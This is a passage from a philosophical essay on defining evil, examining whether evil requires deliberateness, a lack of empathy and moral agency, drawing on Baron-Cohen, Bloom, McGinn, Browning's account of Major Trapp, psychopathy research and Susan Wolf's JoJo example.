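"Deliberate" should therefore mean intended or knowingly accepted. This definition covers the cost-cutting owner and the official who thinks only of his promotion, without listing every possible motive.

The broader meaning would include too much if it made a government evil for opening a motorway on which it knows people will die. But the government has a justification, as the surgeon does and the cost-cutting owner does not. The motorway takes ambulances to hospitals and people to work, drivers know that roads are dangerous, and the government can put up barriers and speed limits. Some cases will remain hard, such as a tobacco company that knows how many of its customers will die but sells only to adults who know it too. People would disagree about whether the company's conduct is justified whatever they meant by "deliberate".

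A person can do evil without being certain that harm will follow. If a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger, she will probably live. But he is willing to kill her for fun, and if she dies, he has done evil even though the odds were in her favour. Courts have long treated some killings of this kind as murder. Open Casebook explains that lawyers called them "depraved-heart" murders, and that the essential idea was extreme recklessness about the risk of death.

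Dave, who drives home drunk after his friend's death and kills a family, is different. He ought to have known how dangerous he was, and perhaps he would have said so when sober. But he gets into the car expecting to arrive home, without deciding that the trip is worth other people's lives. Formosa allows that extreme recklessness or even negligence might sometimes be evil. The man with the revolver shows that recklessness can be. Negligence is more doubtful, because the careless owner never accepts any harm. He is guilty of a terrible wrong, and a court should punish him, but it is misleading to put him in the same category as someone who knowingly poisons a village.

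He would belong in that category if he had made sure not to know. Suppose the chemist sends the owner a report marked "urgent: drinking water", and he guesses what it contains and shreds it unread. He can truthfully say that nobody told him, but by destroying the report he has already accepted what he expects to find in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several ways people deceive themselves like this, such as avoiding a thought, failing to make enquiries and distracting themselves with excuses.

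The agent also does not have to know that the act is wrong. Formosa imagines an SS bureaucrat who has convinced himself that the deportations are his duty. Singer would hesitate to call this evil, because he says that someone who judges his act to be good does not do evil, although he makes an exception for fanatics who would call the same treatment evil if their own people suffered it. Formosa thinks that the bureaucrat's rationalisations do not excuse him. It seems to be enough that the bureaucrat knows the people on the trains will die, even though he is mistaken about whether their deaths matter.

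Intended harm must also lack an adequate justification. Otherwise the judge who wants a murderer to suffer in prison would meet the condition for deliberateness even if the sentence were just. So an act is deliberate in the sense that evil requires if the agent, without adequate justification, intends the harm or knowingly accepts it or a grave risk of it.

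## Whether evil requires a lack of empathy

According to the empathy condition, an act is evil only if the agent lacks feeling for the victims. The factory owner who poisons a river to save money and the official who fills trains to win a promotion both meet this condition, because they know that people will die and are not troubled by it. The condition is harder to test than the other three because people use "empathy" to mean several different things.

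### Kinds of empathy

Peterson (2017) follows many psychologists in distinguishing two kinds of empathy in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels, which both good therapists and good con artists have. Affective empathy, which Peterson calls emotional empathy, is being moved by another person's feelings in a fitting way.

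Peterson thinks empathy requires feeling the same emotion as the other person, or at least an unpleasant one when theirs is unpleasant. He thinks it would be too strict to require an equally strong feeling, since someone who winces when a skier crashes feels much less pain than the skier does. But if any emotion counted, a sadist's excitement at a scream would qualify as empathy, so he rejects that standard as too lax. The person must also be aware of sharing the feeling, which excludes babies who start crying because other babies are crying.

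People can lack empathy permanently, or only for a time or towards certain people. Suppose three prison guards each leave a prisoner in a freezing cell overnight. Adam is so bad at reading people that he mistakes the prisoner's shivering for defiance. Brian knows how much the prisoner is suffering, but nobody's pain has ever upset him. Colin knows too, and after his shift he sits up all night with his sick daughter, but he feels nothing for prisoners.

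The empathy condition is plausible only if it means that the agent feels no affective empathy for this victim during this act. Both Brian and Colin meet it on that reading. If it required a lack of cognitive empathy, it would apply only to Adam, who is the least like an evildoer. He may not realise that he is doing serious harm, so he may fail the intention condition. If it required a lasting inability to feel for others, it would apply to Brian but wrongly exclude Colin, whose tenderness at home does not help the man in the cell.

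### Empathy erosion

Simon Baron-Cohen, a Cambridge psychologist who studies autism, is the best-known defender of a link between cruelty and a lack of empathy. In *The Science of Evil* (2011), he argues that the concept of "empathy erosion" is scientifically useful for explaining cruelty, unlike the word "evil". He believes that a particular brain circuit produces empathy and "goes down" when people commit acts of cruelty. This may happen briefly, for example under stress. In other people, genes or childhood neglect kept the circuit from developing normally.

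Baron-Cohen places everyone on a scale from zero to six degrees of empathy, with most people somewhere in the middle. He calls some people at the bottom "Zero Negative". They include people with borderline personality disorder and people with psychopathy, a personality condition marked by shallow emotion, callousness and lack of guilt. He calls autistic people "Zero Positive" because he thinks their difficulty with empathy comes with a talent for spotting patterns.

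He claims that cruelty always involves zero empathy, but that zero empathy does not always lead to cruelty. This is a good reason not to replace the word "evil" with "empathy erosion". An exhausted nurse whose empathy has eroded may feel nothing for her patients but still treat them well, and so do nothing wrong. People who call the Byrd murder evil are also condemning it, which they can't do just by describing the killers' brains, even if the description helps to explain the murder.

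Reviewing Baron-Cohen's book under its British title, *Zero Degrees of Empathy*, the psychiatrist Steve Pearce (2011) raises a different problem with the claim that cruelty always involves zero empathy. He objects that Baron-Cohen simply assumes that people who can empathise must have temporarily stopped doing so whenever they are cruel. If the cruelty is the only evidence that their empathy failed, no cruel act could count against the theory. A fair test would need independent evidence of what they felt at the time.

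Pearce also doubts that personality disorders explain much cruelty. Tens of thousands of people took part in the Holocaust, and they cannot all have had a personality disorder. He thinks group pressure, hierarchy and self-interest matter too. He also thinks Baron-Cohen leaves out the person who knows what his act will do and can still empathise, but chooses to act anyway.

People often credit a similar view, that evil is the absence of empathy, to Gustave Gilbert, the American psychologist who talked to the Nazi leaders in their cells during the Nuremberg trials. The line comes from *Nuremberg*, a television drama from 2000, where Gilbert's character says it. It does not seem to appear in Gilbert's *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). Gilbert did write there that Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, was intellectually normal but had an extreme lack of empathy. He did not offer this judgment of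 one man as a definition of evil.

### Moral blindness and missing barriers

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Johan Vetlesen argues in *Perception, Empathy, and Judgment* (1994) that people need empathy to notice that someone's welfare is at stake. A person who feels nothing for others may reason well about right and wrong but fail to see when such reasoning is needed. Vetlesen therefore thinks that Eichmann's main failing was insensitivity, not thoughtlessness, as Arendt claimed.

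This seems to support the empathy condition, but Vetlesen's definition of evil does not include empathy. *Evil and Human Agency* (2005) defines evil as intentionally inflicting pain and suffering on another human being against her will, and causing her serious and foreseeable harm. Someone can consistently believe that a lack of empathy explains much evil but is not required for it, just as someone can believe that drinking explains many fights without making drunkenness part of the definition of a fight.

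Adam Morton's *On Evil* (2004) describes a broader failure. Most people who want a colleague's job never consider killing him to get it. Morton thinks mental barriers keep people from seriously considering such options. He calls an act evil when it results from a strategy or learned procedure that gets around the barriers people should have against harming or humiliating others. For example, a soldier may learn to think of villagers as vermin, or an official may learn to stop thinking about a decision once he has received an order.

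Pity can be one of these barriers, but so can a religious rule against killing, respect for the law or horror at the sight of blood. Morton can therefore explain why a person with very little pity may never hurt anyone, and why a compassionate person may do something terrible after learning to set pity aside.

His account also has difficulties as a definition. An office bully may have taught himself to think of humiliating people as "banter", and so got past a barrier that should have stopped him. The account therefore needs a threshold of harm, as the suffering condition does. It can also be hard to say which barriers people should have. An army trains its soldiers to overcome their reluctance to kill, and whether that is wrong depends partly on whether the war is just.

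### The sadist

Sadists need cognitive empathy. A torturer who wants to hear his victim beg will get no satisfaction if she is unconscious, and the better he understands what frightens her, the more he can hurt her. The German philosopher Max Scheler argued in *The Nature of Sympathy* that a cruel man enjoys the pain he causes because he is aware of it. Scheler contrasted cruelty with brutality, in which a person disregards what others feel.

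But a sadist enjoys other people's pain when it ought to distress him, so he still lacks empathy as the definition requires, as long as the definition means affective empathy.

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for a milder form of sadism in psychology students. In their first experiment, 71 students filled in questionnaires with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". They then chose between killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring painful ice water. The bugs were named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

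Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill the bugs, and they had the highest average sadism scores. Each extra point on the sadism scale multiplied the odds of a crueller choice by about 3.4, after the researchers adjusted for gender, fear of bugs and three other unpleasant personality traits. This estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 10.8. When they did not adjust for gender and fear of bugs, the result was not statistically significant. Among the students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another task.

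In the second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against someone they believed was sitting in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with white noise, but the opponent never did. When blasting took no effort, students who scored higher on sadism gave stronger blasts (a correlation of .57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), as did students who scored higher on psychopathy (.62). Other students had to count letters in nonsense text before they could deliver a blast. The researchers concluded that only the sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, but this conclusion rests on a group of 39 students and a result that fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = .08).

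The questionnaires also measured empathy. Students with higher sadism scores reported much less concern for other people (a correlation of −.56), but were only a little less likely to say they tried to see things from others' point of view (−.24). This fits Scheler's picture of someone who understands pain and isn't sorry about it, although both figures rely on self-reports.

A lack of affective empathy does not fully describe a sadist, however. *Disentangling Counter-Empathy*, a 2025 study, found that people who scored higher on a measure of sadistic feeling were more willing to inflict emotional harm in imagined situations, even after the researchers statistically controlled for empathy. Feeling no distress at other people's pain gives someone no particular reason to cause it. A sadist is also dangerous because he enjoys their pain and so has a reason to inflict it.

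### Victims whom perpetrators see as human

Many people think perpetrators can commit atrocities only if they stop seeing their victims as human. If that were true, evil would require something close to a lack of cognitive empathy.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that dehumanisation contributes to only some violence. They define dehumanisation as failing to recognise another person's mind, including the ability to plan, feel pain and love. People commit instrumental violence to get something, such as money, and moral violence because they think the victim deserves it. The researchers expected dehumanisation to make only instrumental violence easier, because someone who wants to punish a person wants him to understand why he is suffering.

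They ran five online experiments with American participants. In the first, with 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −.39). Perceived humanity had almost no relation to approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers (−.01). The second experiment, with 101 people, was about drone strikes. Participants approved more of strikes that killed Iraqi civilians if they saw the civilians as less human (−.34), but perceived humanity had no clear relation to approval of strikes that killed terrorists (.11).

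The third experiment tested cause and effect more directly. The researchers asked 363 people whether they would break a stranger's thumb. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John and was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. When the reward was two million dollars, average willingness on a seven-point scale was 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. When the reason for harming him was that he recruited poor young women into prostitution, the description made hardly any difference (4.04 and 4.13). But the contrast between the two situations was again only marginally significant (p = .086).

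In a fourth experiment with 352 people, those who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for ten dollars rated him as less human than did those who imagined no harm. In the fifth, 362 people read about a stranger who was asleep, which makes people attribute less of a mind to someone. Those who imagined pricking him as a punishment rated him as more human than did those who only read that he was immoral. They may have wanted him to be able to learn his lesson.

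These participants only imagined harm, and harm done with a pin is very different from genocide. According to *Dehumanization and mass violence*, little empirical evidence links dehumanisation to actual mass violence. Researchers also disagree about how to define dehumanisation. In *Reply to Fincher et al.*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defend their narrow definition against critics who wanted them to study other dimensions of dehumanisation, such as those that might be involved when one group calls another "rats". People who use that insult often know very well that its target can feel humiliated.

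Even if Rai and colleagues are right, they have not found evildoers with affective empathy. A man who beats someone for insulting his family may want his victim to feel every blow, and so must see him as a being with feelings, but he need not be distressed by those feelings. A perpetrator who is distressed by his victim's suffering is a stronger counterexample to the claim that evil requires a lack of empathy.

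### Perpetrators who feel pity

In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded a German reserve police battalion, received orders to round up the Jews of Józefów in Poland. The battalion was to send the men fit for work to a camp and shoot everyone else. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how Trapp had tears in his eyes when he explained the task and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. Witnesses saw him weeping during the day. When someone brought him a bleeding girl of about ten, he took her in his arms and told her she would live. His battalion killed about 1,500 people, and he continued to command it through later massacres.

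Trapp knew exactly what he was ordering, and he had no justification for it. If he also felt for the people his men were shooting, his act meets every condition of the definition except lack of empathy. Yet it would be very strange to say it was not evil.

Trapp probably did feel sorry for himself, and that may be why he cried, but self-pity does not explain why he picked up the girl and promised her that she would live. Arendt wrote that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, overcame his men's pity for their victims by turning it towards themselves, so that they thought about the horrible things they had to watch instead of those they did.

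Trapp's men saw tears in his eyes while he was giving the orders. Baron-Cohen could say that Trapp's empathy for the victims must have failed at that moment, but the only reason to think so is that he gave the orders anyway. Pearce objects to assuming a lack of empathy on that basis.

A defender might also say that Trapp's feeling was not a fitting response to those people's terror, because a fitting response would have made him refuse. But if a feeling counts as empathy only when it stops someone from doing harm, then everyone who does harm lacks empathy by definition, and the condition would not help distinguish evil acts from other wrongs.

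The defender could instead accept that Trapp felt real pity and deny that he did evil. Suppose a second major receives the same orders, gives them for the same reasons and feels nothing. His men kill the same number of people in the same way. If evil required a lack of pity, only the second massacre would be evil. Trapp's tears may be relevant to what sort of man he was, but they do not change what he did to the people of Józefów. If anything, he understood better than the second major why he should have refused.

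Perpetrators like Trapp are probably not anomalies. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) that Himmler felt some sympathy for the people whose killing he ordered, but overrode it to follow a vile morality. Someone who believes that killing is his duty can treat pity as a weakness to resist, as other people resist the urge to run from danger. He may even admire himself for going through with the killing.

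Himmler may have feigned sympathy, since he had reasons to present himself as a sensitive man, but the argument does not depend on his sincerity. An inquisitor could weep for a heretic and still have her burned because he believes God commands it. Other motives can outweigh pity, so someone can feel it sincerely and still do something evil.

### People who lack empathy and do no evil

The four-part definition does not make a lack of empathy sufficient for evil, since an act must also meet the other three conditions. But Baron-Cohen's proposal to replace the word "evil" and the line from the film about Gilbert both encourage people to equate a lack of empathy with evil, which is unfair to a great many people.

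Baron-Cohen says that autistic people may have difficulty with both cognitive and affective empathy, but that people with Asperger syndrome (a former diagnosis for some autistic people) have trouble only with the cognitive kind. They may not realise that a remark was rude, and may be mortified when somebody tells them. He adds that autistic people are no more likely than anyone else to be cruel, and that many have strict moral codes based on fairness. In psychopathy, he says, cognitive empathy is intact but affective empathy is not.

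The contrast is useful, but real people do not fit it neatly. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared brain scans of 19 male prisoners with strong psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 other men as they watched happy, angry and disgusted faces or listened to laughter and crying. Brain areas involved in movement and bodily sensation responded less strongly than usual to almost all the expressions in the psychopathic group, and to some of them in the autistic group. Both groups therefore responded unusually to other people's emotions, but only psychopathy is associated with marked violence.

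A person can also be callous without harming anyone. Imagine an accountant who has never been moved by another person's misery. He pays his taxes, keeps his promises and leaves his neighbours alone, because he likes a quiet life and can see that the rules are reasonable. On Morton's account, he isn't evil because he has other barriers against harming people.

People with psychopathy may be able to feel empathy. In a 2013 experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues, 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people watched films of one hand touching or hurting another, and later experienced similar touches themselves. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, explains how the researchers compared brain activity during the two tasks. When the offenders simply watched a hand being hurt, their brain activity overlapped less with their own experience of pain than other people's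 did. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person was feeling, the overlap was similar to other people's. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence of a similar effect in autism, where responses can look relatively normal if the instructions explicitly encourage empathy.

In a larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. When the 37 most psychopathic men imagined the accident happening to themselves, the brain areas involved in empathy for pain responded typically. When they imagined it happening to someone else, their responses were abnormal. Among these 37, men who scored higher for callousness and related traits tended to have a stronger response in the ventral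 striatum, an area linked to reward. Some of them may have enjoyed imagining another person in pain, but the ventral striatum responds to many things, so we can't tell from the scans whether they did.

The studies are hard to compare, because imagining an accident happening to someone else may take less effort than trying to feel what a person in a film is feeling. Similar brain activity also does not prove that anyone cared. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points to a limit in most earlier research, in which psychopathic people only had to watch or listen. Such experiments can show that they do not respond normally, but not that they cannot. That difference matters a great deal for whether they are responsible for what they do, but less for the empathy condition, because Brian, the guard who has never been upset by anyone's pain, feels nothing for his prisoner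 whether or not he could have made himself feel something.

### How closely empathy and violence are related

People with less empathy are, on average, only slightly more aggressive, whereas they should be much more aggressive if a lack of empathy were the main cause of cruelty. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from studies of adults in the general population, at universities and in the criminal justice system, and found an overall correlation of −.11. Differences in empathy therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in aggression. The correlation was −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical aggression and −.09 for sexual aggression.

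These figures are far too small to support a theory that most cruelty comes from people at the bottom of an empathy scale. But most of the studies relied on a few questionnaires in which people rated their own empathy, and callous people may not recognize or admit how callous they are. The questionnaires also measure how empathetic people usually are. Colin, who sits up with his daughter, would score well and still leave a prisoner to freeze. The weak correlation is therefore strong evidence against the idea that evildoers are generally unfeeling people, but much weaker evidence about what they feel for their victims while harming them.

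Studies of offenders suggest the same conclusion. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) combined 38 studies with 6,631 participants and measured the gap between offenders and non-offenders in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The gap was .43 for cognitive empathy and only .19 for affective empathy. The empathy condition might lead one to expect the opposite, since evildoers are supposed to lack affective empathy. However, offenders include car thieves and drug dealers, and few of them are evildoers in the narrow sense.

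Studies of violent offenders are more relevant, but small. Seidel, Pfabigan and colleagues (2013), in *Empathic competencies in violent offenders*, tested 30 violent men and 30 other men on recognising emotions, taking another's perspective and responding emotionally. The violent men were less accurate only at recognising emotions. Mayer (2018), in *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, found no systematic impairment in violent offenders' empathy. The offenders shared less money than other people in a game, but both groups shared substantially more after watching videos designed to arouse empathy.

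Mayer's result suggests that feeling empathy in the moment can change how someone behaves, even if his usual level of empathy predicts very little. Similarity to the victim also seems to matter. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, describes experiments in which people became less aggressive towards someone after learning that they shared a first name or a birthday. In another experiment, people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. Empathy's effect on cruelty may therefore depend mostly on whom people feel it for.

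### When empathy drives cruelty

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy is often a cause of harm. In *Against Empathy* (2016) and several earlier articles, he argues that affective empathy is like a spotlight that shows one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. Peterson discusses two of his examples. In 1987, Americans sent large sums of money to the family of "Baby Jessica", a small child who fell into a well in Texas, though the money had nothing to do with her rescue. In 2005, the disappearance of an American teenager in Aruba received enormous attention during the genocide in Darfur.

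These are cases of neglect, but Bloom believes that empathy can also lead to violence. People who feel the pain of a murdered child's parents may want to hurt whoever they think is responsible, and a politician can use the story of one victim to stir up hatred of immigrants. Lynch mobs in the American South often acted on stories about white women whom black men had supposedly attacked, and the men in these mobs may have felt sincere pity for the women.

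Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo tested a mild version of this idea by examining whether empathy would lead to aggression on behalf of another person (PsyPost, 2014). They told participants about a student who was short of money and about to compete with a stranger for a small cash prize. The participants then decided how much painfully hot sauce the stranger would have to eat. They chose more when the student had written that her money problems frightened her, even though the stranger had not caused those problems.

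But the effect does not always appear. Lasko and Chester (2019), in *The Dark Side of Empathy*, expected people to take revenge for a victim they didn't know, but found that they did not. Giving someone hot sauce is also much less violent than lynching them. There is little laboratory evidence that empathy makes people violent, and Bloom's argument depends more on history and on the ordinary experience of wanting revenge for someone else.

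Peterson's main reply is that Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who makes a similar case, treat empathy as a trait that cannot be improved. He argues that if people can learn to feel empathy for a wider range of others, they should cultivate it as they do other virtues and let reason guide it. He agrees that empathy is not enough to make someone act well, but thinks nobody can be fully moral without it.

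This is a good answer to anyone who wants to get rid of empathy, but training has limits. A person can learn to care about a foreigner as much as a neighbour, but nobody can feel the separate grief of every family in Darfur. At that scale, even warm-hearted people need principles and numbers to decide whom to help. Bloom and Prinz also point out that people with Asperger syndrome can follow moral principles despite their difficulties with empathy, so good conduct probably doesn't always depend on empathy.

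Bloom's argument is compatible with the empathy condition. The men in the lynch mob pity the woman, but they lack empathy for their victim, since they feel nothing for the man they are hanging or enjoy his fear. The argument does show that asking how much empathy someone has is often the wrong question. More feeling for the woman would only have made the mob angrier, while some feeling for the man, or a sheriff who insisted on a trial, might have saved him.

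### What remains of the condition

The evidence supports the claim that some people find it easier to do serious harm when they feel little distress for the person they are harming, especially if they are doing it for gain. This claim about a common cause of evil is much weaker than the empathy condition, and it has exceptions in both directions. Trapp gave the orders even though he felt pity, while the callous accountant feels no pity and hurts nobody.

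The definition does not need to include a lack of empathy. It already requires that the harm lack an adequate justification, which excludes both the compassionate surgeon and her cold colleague. All evildoers go ahead when their victims' suffering or death should have stopped them, whether they feel nothing for their victims or weep for them.

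## Which beings can do evil

A victim's suffering should have stopped a being only if it could have done so. Nobody thinks a rattlesnake should have spared the hiker it bit. The agency condition must therefore require more than everyday intelligence, but it is not obvious how much more.

### What "intelligent" has to mean

A cat spends twenty minutes catching a mouse and letting it go. A three-year-old girl who is jealous of her baby brother pinches him until he screams. A babysitter pinches the same baby just as hard, night after night, because she resents his parents. Only the babysitter seems capable of evil, so the agency condition should include her and exclude the cat and the girl.

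If "intelligent" means able to solve problems, all three qualify, and the condition excludes very little besides earthquakes. The cat guesses which way the mouse will run and blocks the gap under the fridge, and the girl waits until her mother has left the room.

Being able to form intentions isn't a much harder condition to meet. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that on some minimal accounts even bacteria are agents, because their behaviour is directed at goals. The standard theory of intentional action is stricter and requires that mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause the behaviour in the right way. The girl certainly meets this requirement, and the cat probably does too, since it wants the mouse and believes the mouse is behind the fridge.

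If doing evil requires understanding that others suffer, the cat probably can't do it. It responds to squeaks and movement, but there is little reason to think it knows the mouse is in pain. The girl understands a good deal about her brother's pain and still isn't an evildoer. She knows from being pinched that pinching hurts, and she pinches him because it hurts.

The girl doesn't grasp moral reasons. She knows that her mother will be cross, but she has at most a dim idea that her brother's pain would be a reason to stop even if her mother didn't mind. Semler says that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they don't yet have moral concepts, and divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can get home faster by a route on which he will injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it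 as counting against the faster route, and be able to change his plans because of it. The girl notices her brother crying but doesn't treat it as a reason not to pinch him, and at three she might not manage to hold back even if she did. The babysitter has all three abilities but ignores the moral reasons against what she is doing.

Therefore, only the reading that requires understanding moral reasons gives the right answer in all three cases. Its boundary is vague because children develop this understanding gradually. A ten-year-old who torments a smaller child for weeks understands much more than the girl and probably less than the babysitter, and a definition can't settle whether he understands enough to do evil.

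### McGinn's destruction of the good

Colin McGinn defines evil as the intentional destruction of the good. To destroy something is to make it stop existing, and the goods he lists include life, happiness, knowledge, innocence, freedom, friendship and beauty. An evildoer must intend the act as the destruction of something good, and so must have the concept of destroying something good. A baby can knock over the king on a chessboard but can't resign the game, because it has no idea what resigning is. Similarly, a cat can kill a mouse but can't set out to destroy something good. McGinn suggests that humans may have become capable of evil by acquiring this concept.

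He also thinks evildoers need a sophisticated mind because they try to hide what they are doing, sometimes even from themselves. People are not proud of destroying what they recognise as good, he argues. But concealment is a poor sign of evil, since the jealous girl hides her pinching and lynch mobs often killed in front of large crowds.

McGinn uses some examples to argue that evil need not involve harm. In one, a scientist spikes a rival's drink with a chemical that reduces her intelligence to average. She may be quite happy afterwards, and McGinn doubts that the scientist has harmed her. But it is at least as natural to say that the scientist has harmed her badly without her noticing, since she has lost abilities she had built her life around.

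McGinn has more trouble with people who destroy something good to get something else. An ordinary thief is not evil, in his view, because the thief wants the goods and would happily leave the owner's life undisturbed. A robber who needs only to twist his victim's arm is not evil if he stops there, but he is evil if he uses a brick, because he destroys more than the robbery requires. Yet McGinn's list of evildoers includes Macbeth, who likes and admires King Duncan but murders him for his throne; Judas, who betrays Jesus for money; and Eva, an invented university administrator who ruins an innocent professor to win political credit. Like the thief, all three would have been content to get what they wanted another way.

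McGinn has to choose whether evil requires aiming to destroy something good, or only destroying it knowingly and without justification. On the first definition, Macbeth did no evil. On the second, a robber who cripples a man for his wallet does evil, even if he uses no more force than he needs, and so does the cost-cutting factory owner. The second definition is better. It excludes petty theft only because the harm is too small, but McGinn's theory needs a threshold of harm in any case. Without one, a boy who enviously kicks over his sister's beautiful sandcastle would be doing evil, since he is trying to destroy something good.

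A different case challenges the requirement that evildoers have the concept of good. Suppose a camp guard sincerely believes that his prisoners are vermin whose lives are worth nothing, so he doesn't think he is destroying anything good. McGinn answers that ideologues deceive themselves. He says that the Nazis covertly acknowledged the talents of the Jews they murdered, and in a reply to a reader he adds that an ideologue's evil motives may be unconscious. This may well be true of some perpetrators, but McGinn cannot assume it of all of them, any more than Baron-Cohen can assume that everyone who is cruel has stopped feeling empathy.

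An evildoer must be able to recognise what is good about the lives he destroys, even if, like the SS bureaucrat, he fails to do so. The cat lacks this ability, so it cannot do evil.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

It is unclear whether a murderer who has never cared about anyone understands moral reasons at all, even though such a murderer is many people's idea of an evil person.

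Courts in English-speaking countries have long used the M'Naghten rules, which count a defendant as insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Many philosophers believe the same rules determine when people are morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman with schizophrenia who attacks her neighbour under the delusion that the neighbour is a demon. She thinks she is defending herself, so she is not responsible for the attack.

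A psychopathic man who attacks his neighbour has no such delusion and knows he is hurting a human being. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows it is wrong, largely because they disagree about what it takes to believe that something is wrong.

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong has at least some inclination to avoid it. On this view, a man who steals from his mother to buy heroin may still know that he is doing wrong, as long as he is at least slightly reluctant. But psychopaths seem completely indifferent to whether their acts are right or wrong. Internalists conclude that psychopaths do not really believe that murder is wrong, and at most believe that it breaks society's conventions.

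Motivational externalists think that knowing right from wrong takes only the intellectual ability to tell them apart, so someone can know the difference without caring about it. They see no reason to doubt that psychopaths, who have no intellectual deficiency, know murder is wrong.

Putting your elbows on the table breaks a convention, and there would be nothing wrong with it if everyone agreed to drop the convention. Stabbing a guest is morally wrong, whatever everyone has agreed. Testing whether psychopathic people can tell such cases apart would not settle the dispute between externalists and internalists, because they disagree about whether recognising the difference is enough for knowing right from wrong. If a psychopathic man sorted every example correctly, the externalist would say that he knows right from wrong. The internalist could say that he has only learnt how other people sort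 the examples, much as a colour-blind man learns that ripe tomatoes are red.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, sides with those who doubt that psychopaths are full moral agents. She draws on Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths can report what others consider right and wrong but do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons, and that they are not to blame for being this way. She adds that more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate pain better, so they may be insensitive to other people's pain partly because they feel less of their own. But this is only a correlation, and a high tolerance for pain, which many boxers have, is hardly an excuse.

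Semler points out that psychopaths' behaviour has other explanations. They may understand and correctly apply moral concepts, but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to act on them. In that case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Even if they are not moral agents, that may be because they govern themselves poorly in general, not because they lack empathy.

### Too little empathy to be evil

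The dispute about psychopaths creates a problem for the four-part definition, which requires evildoers to lack empathy and yet to understand moral reasons. If internalists are right, someone who lacks all concern for others cannot understand moral reasons, so he meets the empathy condition but fails the agency condition. The people whom Marcus Singer calls "monstrous" would then be dangerous, as tigers are, but incapable of evil.

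Feeling nothing about someone's suffering is different from being unable to respond to it, and this distinction solves part of the problem. Colin, the guard with the sick daughter, feels nothing for his prisoner, but he understands why a person's suffering matters, since he would never leave his daughter in a freezing cell. His lack of empathy is selective, so it doesn't excuse him.

Brian, the guard who has never been upset by anyone's pain, is the difficult case. He could not respond to moral reasons if doing so required feeling for others. But the callous accountant feels no more for others than Brian does, and he still treats them decently. If the accountant can work out how to treat people, it isn't unfair to expect the same of Brian. Brian would be excused if he had no way to treat another person's suffering as a reason against doing what he wants.

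Some psychopathic people may be in that position, but there is reason to doubt that most are. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and in some experiments psychopathic offenders responded more like other people when researchers told them to imagine what someone was feeling. Their complaints may also show that they understand what it is to wrong someone. Suppose a man who feels nothing for the people he has robbed protests that it is unfair of another prisoner to steal his radio. He may simply want the radio back and know that calling the theft unfair will help him get it. But if he means it, he already has the idea of wronging a person and could apply it to his own victims.

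The tension therefore arises only for someone who cannot respond to moral reasons. It is another reason to leave lack of empathy out of the definition, because the more permanent and complete the lack, the weaker the case for calling the person an evildoer.

### JoJo and bad upbringings

Someone may also fail to understand moral reasons because of what he was taught. The philosopher Susan Wolf, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines JoJo, the son of a ruthless dictator called Jo. Jo sees nothing wrong with torturing or executing innocent people, and enjoys the unlimited power he feels when he orders it. As part of a special education, JoJo spends much of each day with his father. He grows up with his father's values and has innocent people tortured too.

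Wolf argues that JoJo is not responsible for this. His upbringing has left him unable to judge that torture is wrong, just as psychosis can leave someone unable to judge what is real, so he meets the M'Naghten definition of insanity. Unlike a psychopath, he may be capable of affection, and he may have learnt so well from his father because he adored him.

If JoJo really cannot see that torture is wrong, Wolf is probably right. But it matters how strictly one takes "cannot". Jo may have learnt his values from his own father, who learnt them from his, and by the same reasoning nobody in the dynasty would have done evil. It is also hard to believe that JoJo remains unable to learn better all his life. At eight, he has only his father's word for how the world works. By forty, he has heard hundreds of people beg, he knows how much he would hate to be in their place, and he has probably noticed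 some of his guards looking away. His excuse becomes weaker each year because he has had more chances to see what he is doing.

This also explains why JoJo differs from the SS bureaucrat who convinced himself that the deportations were his duty. The bureaucrat had grown up among people who believed that killing innocent people was wrong, and he was able to believe it too, but he talked himself out of it. JoJo, as Wolf describes him, was never able to believe it.

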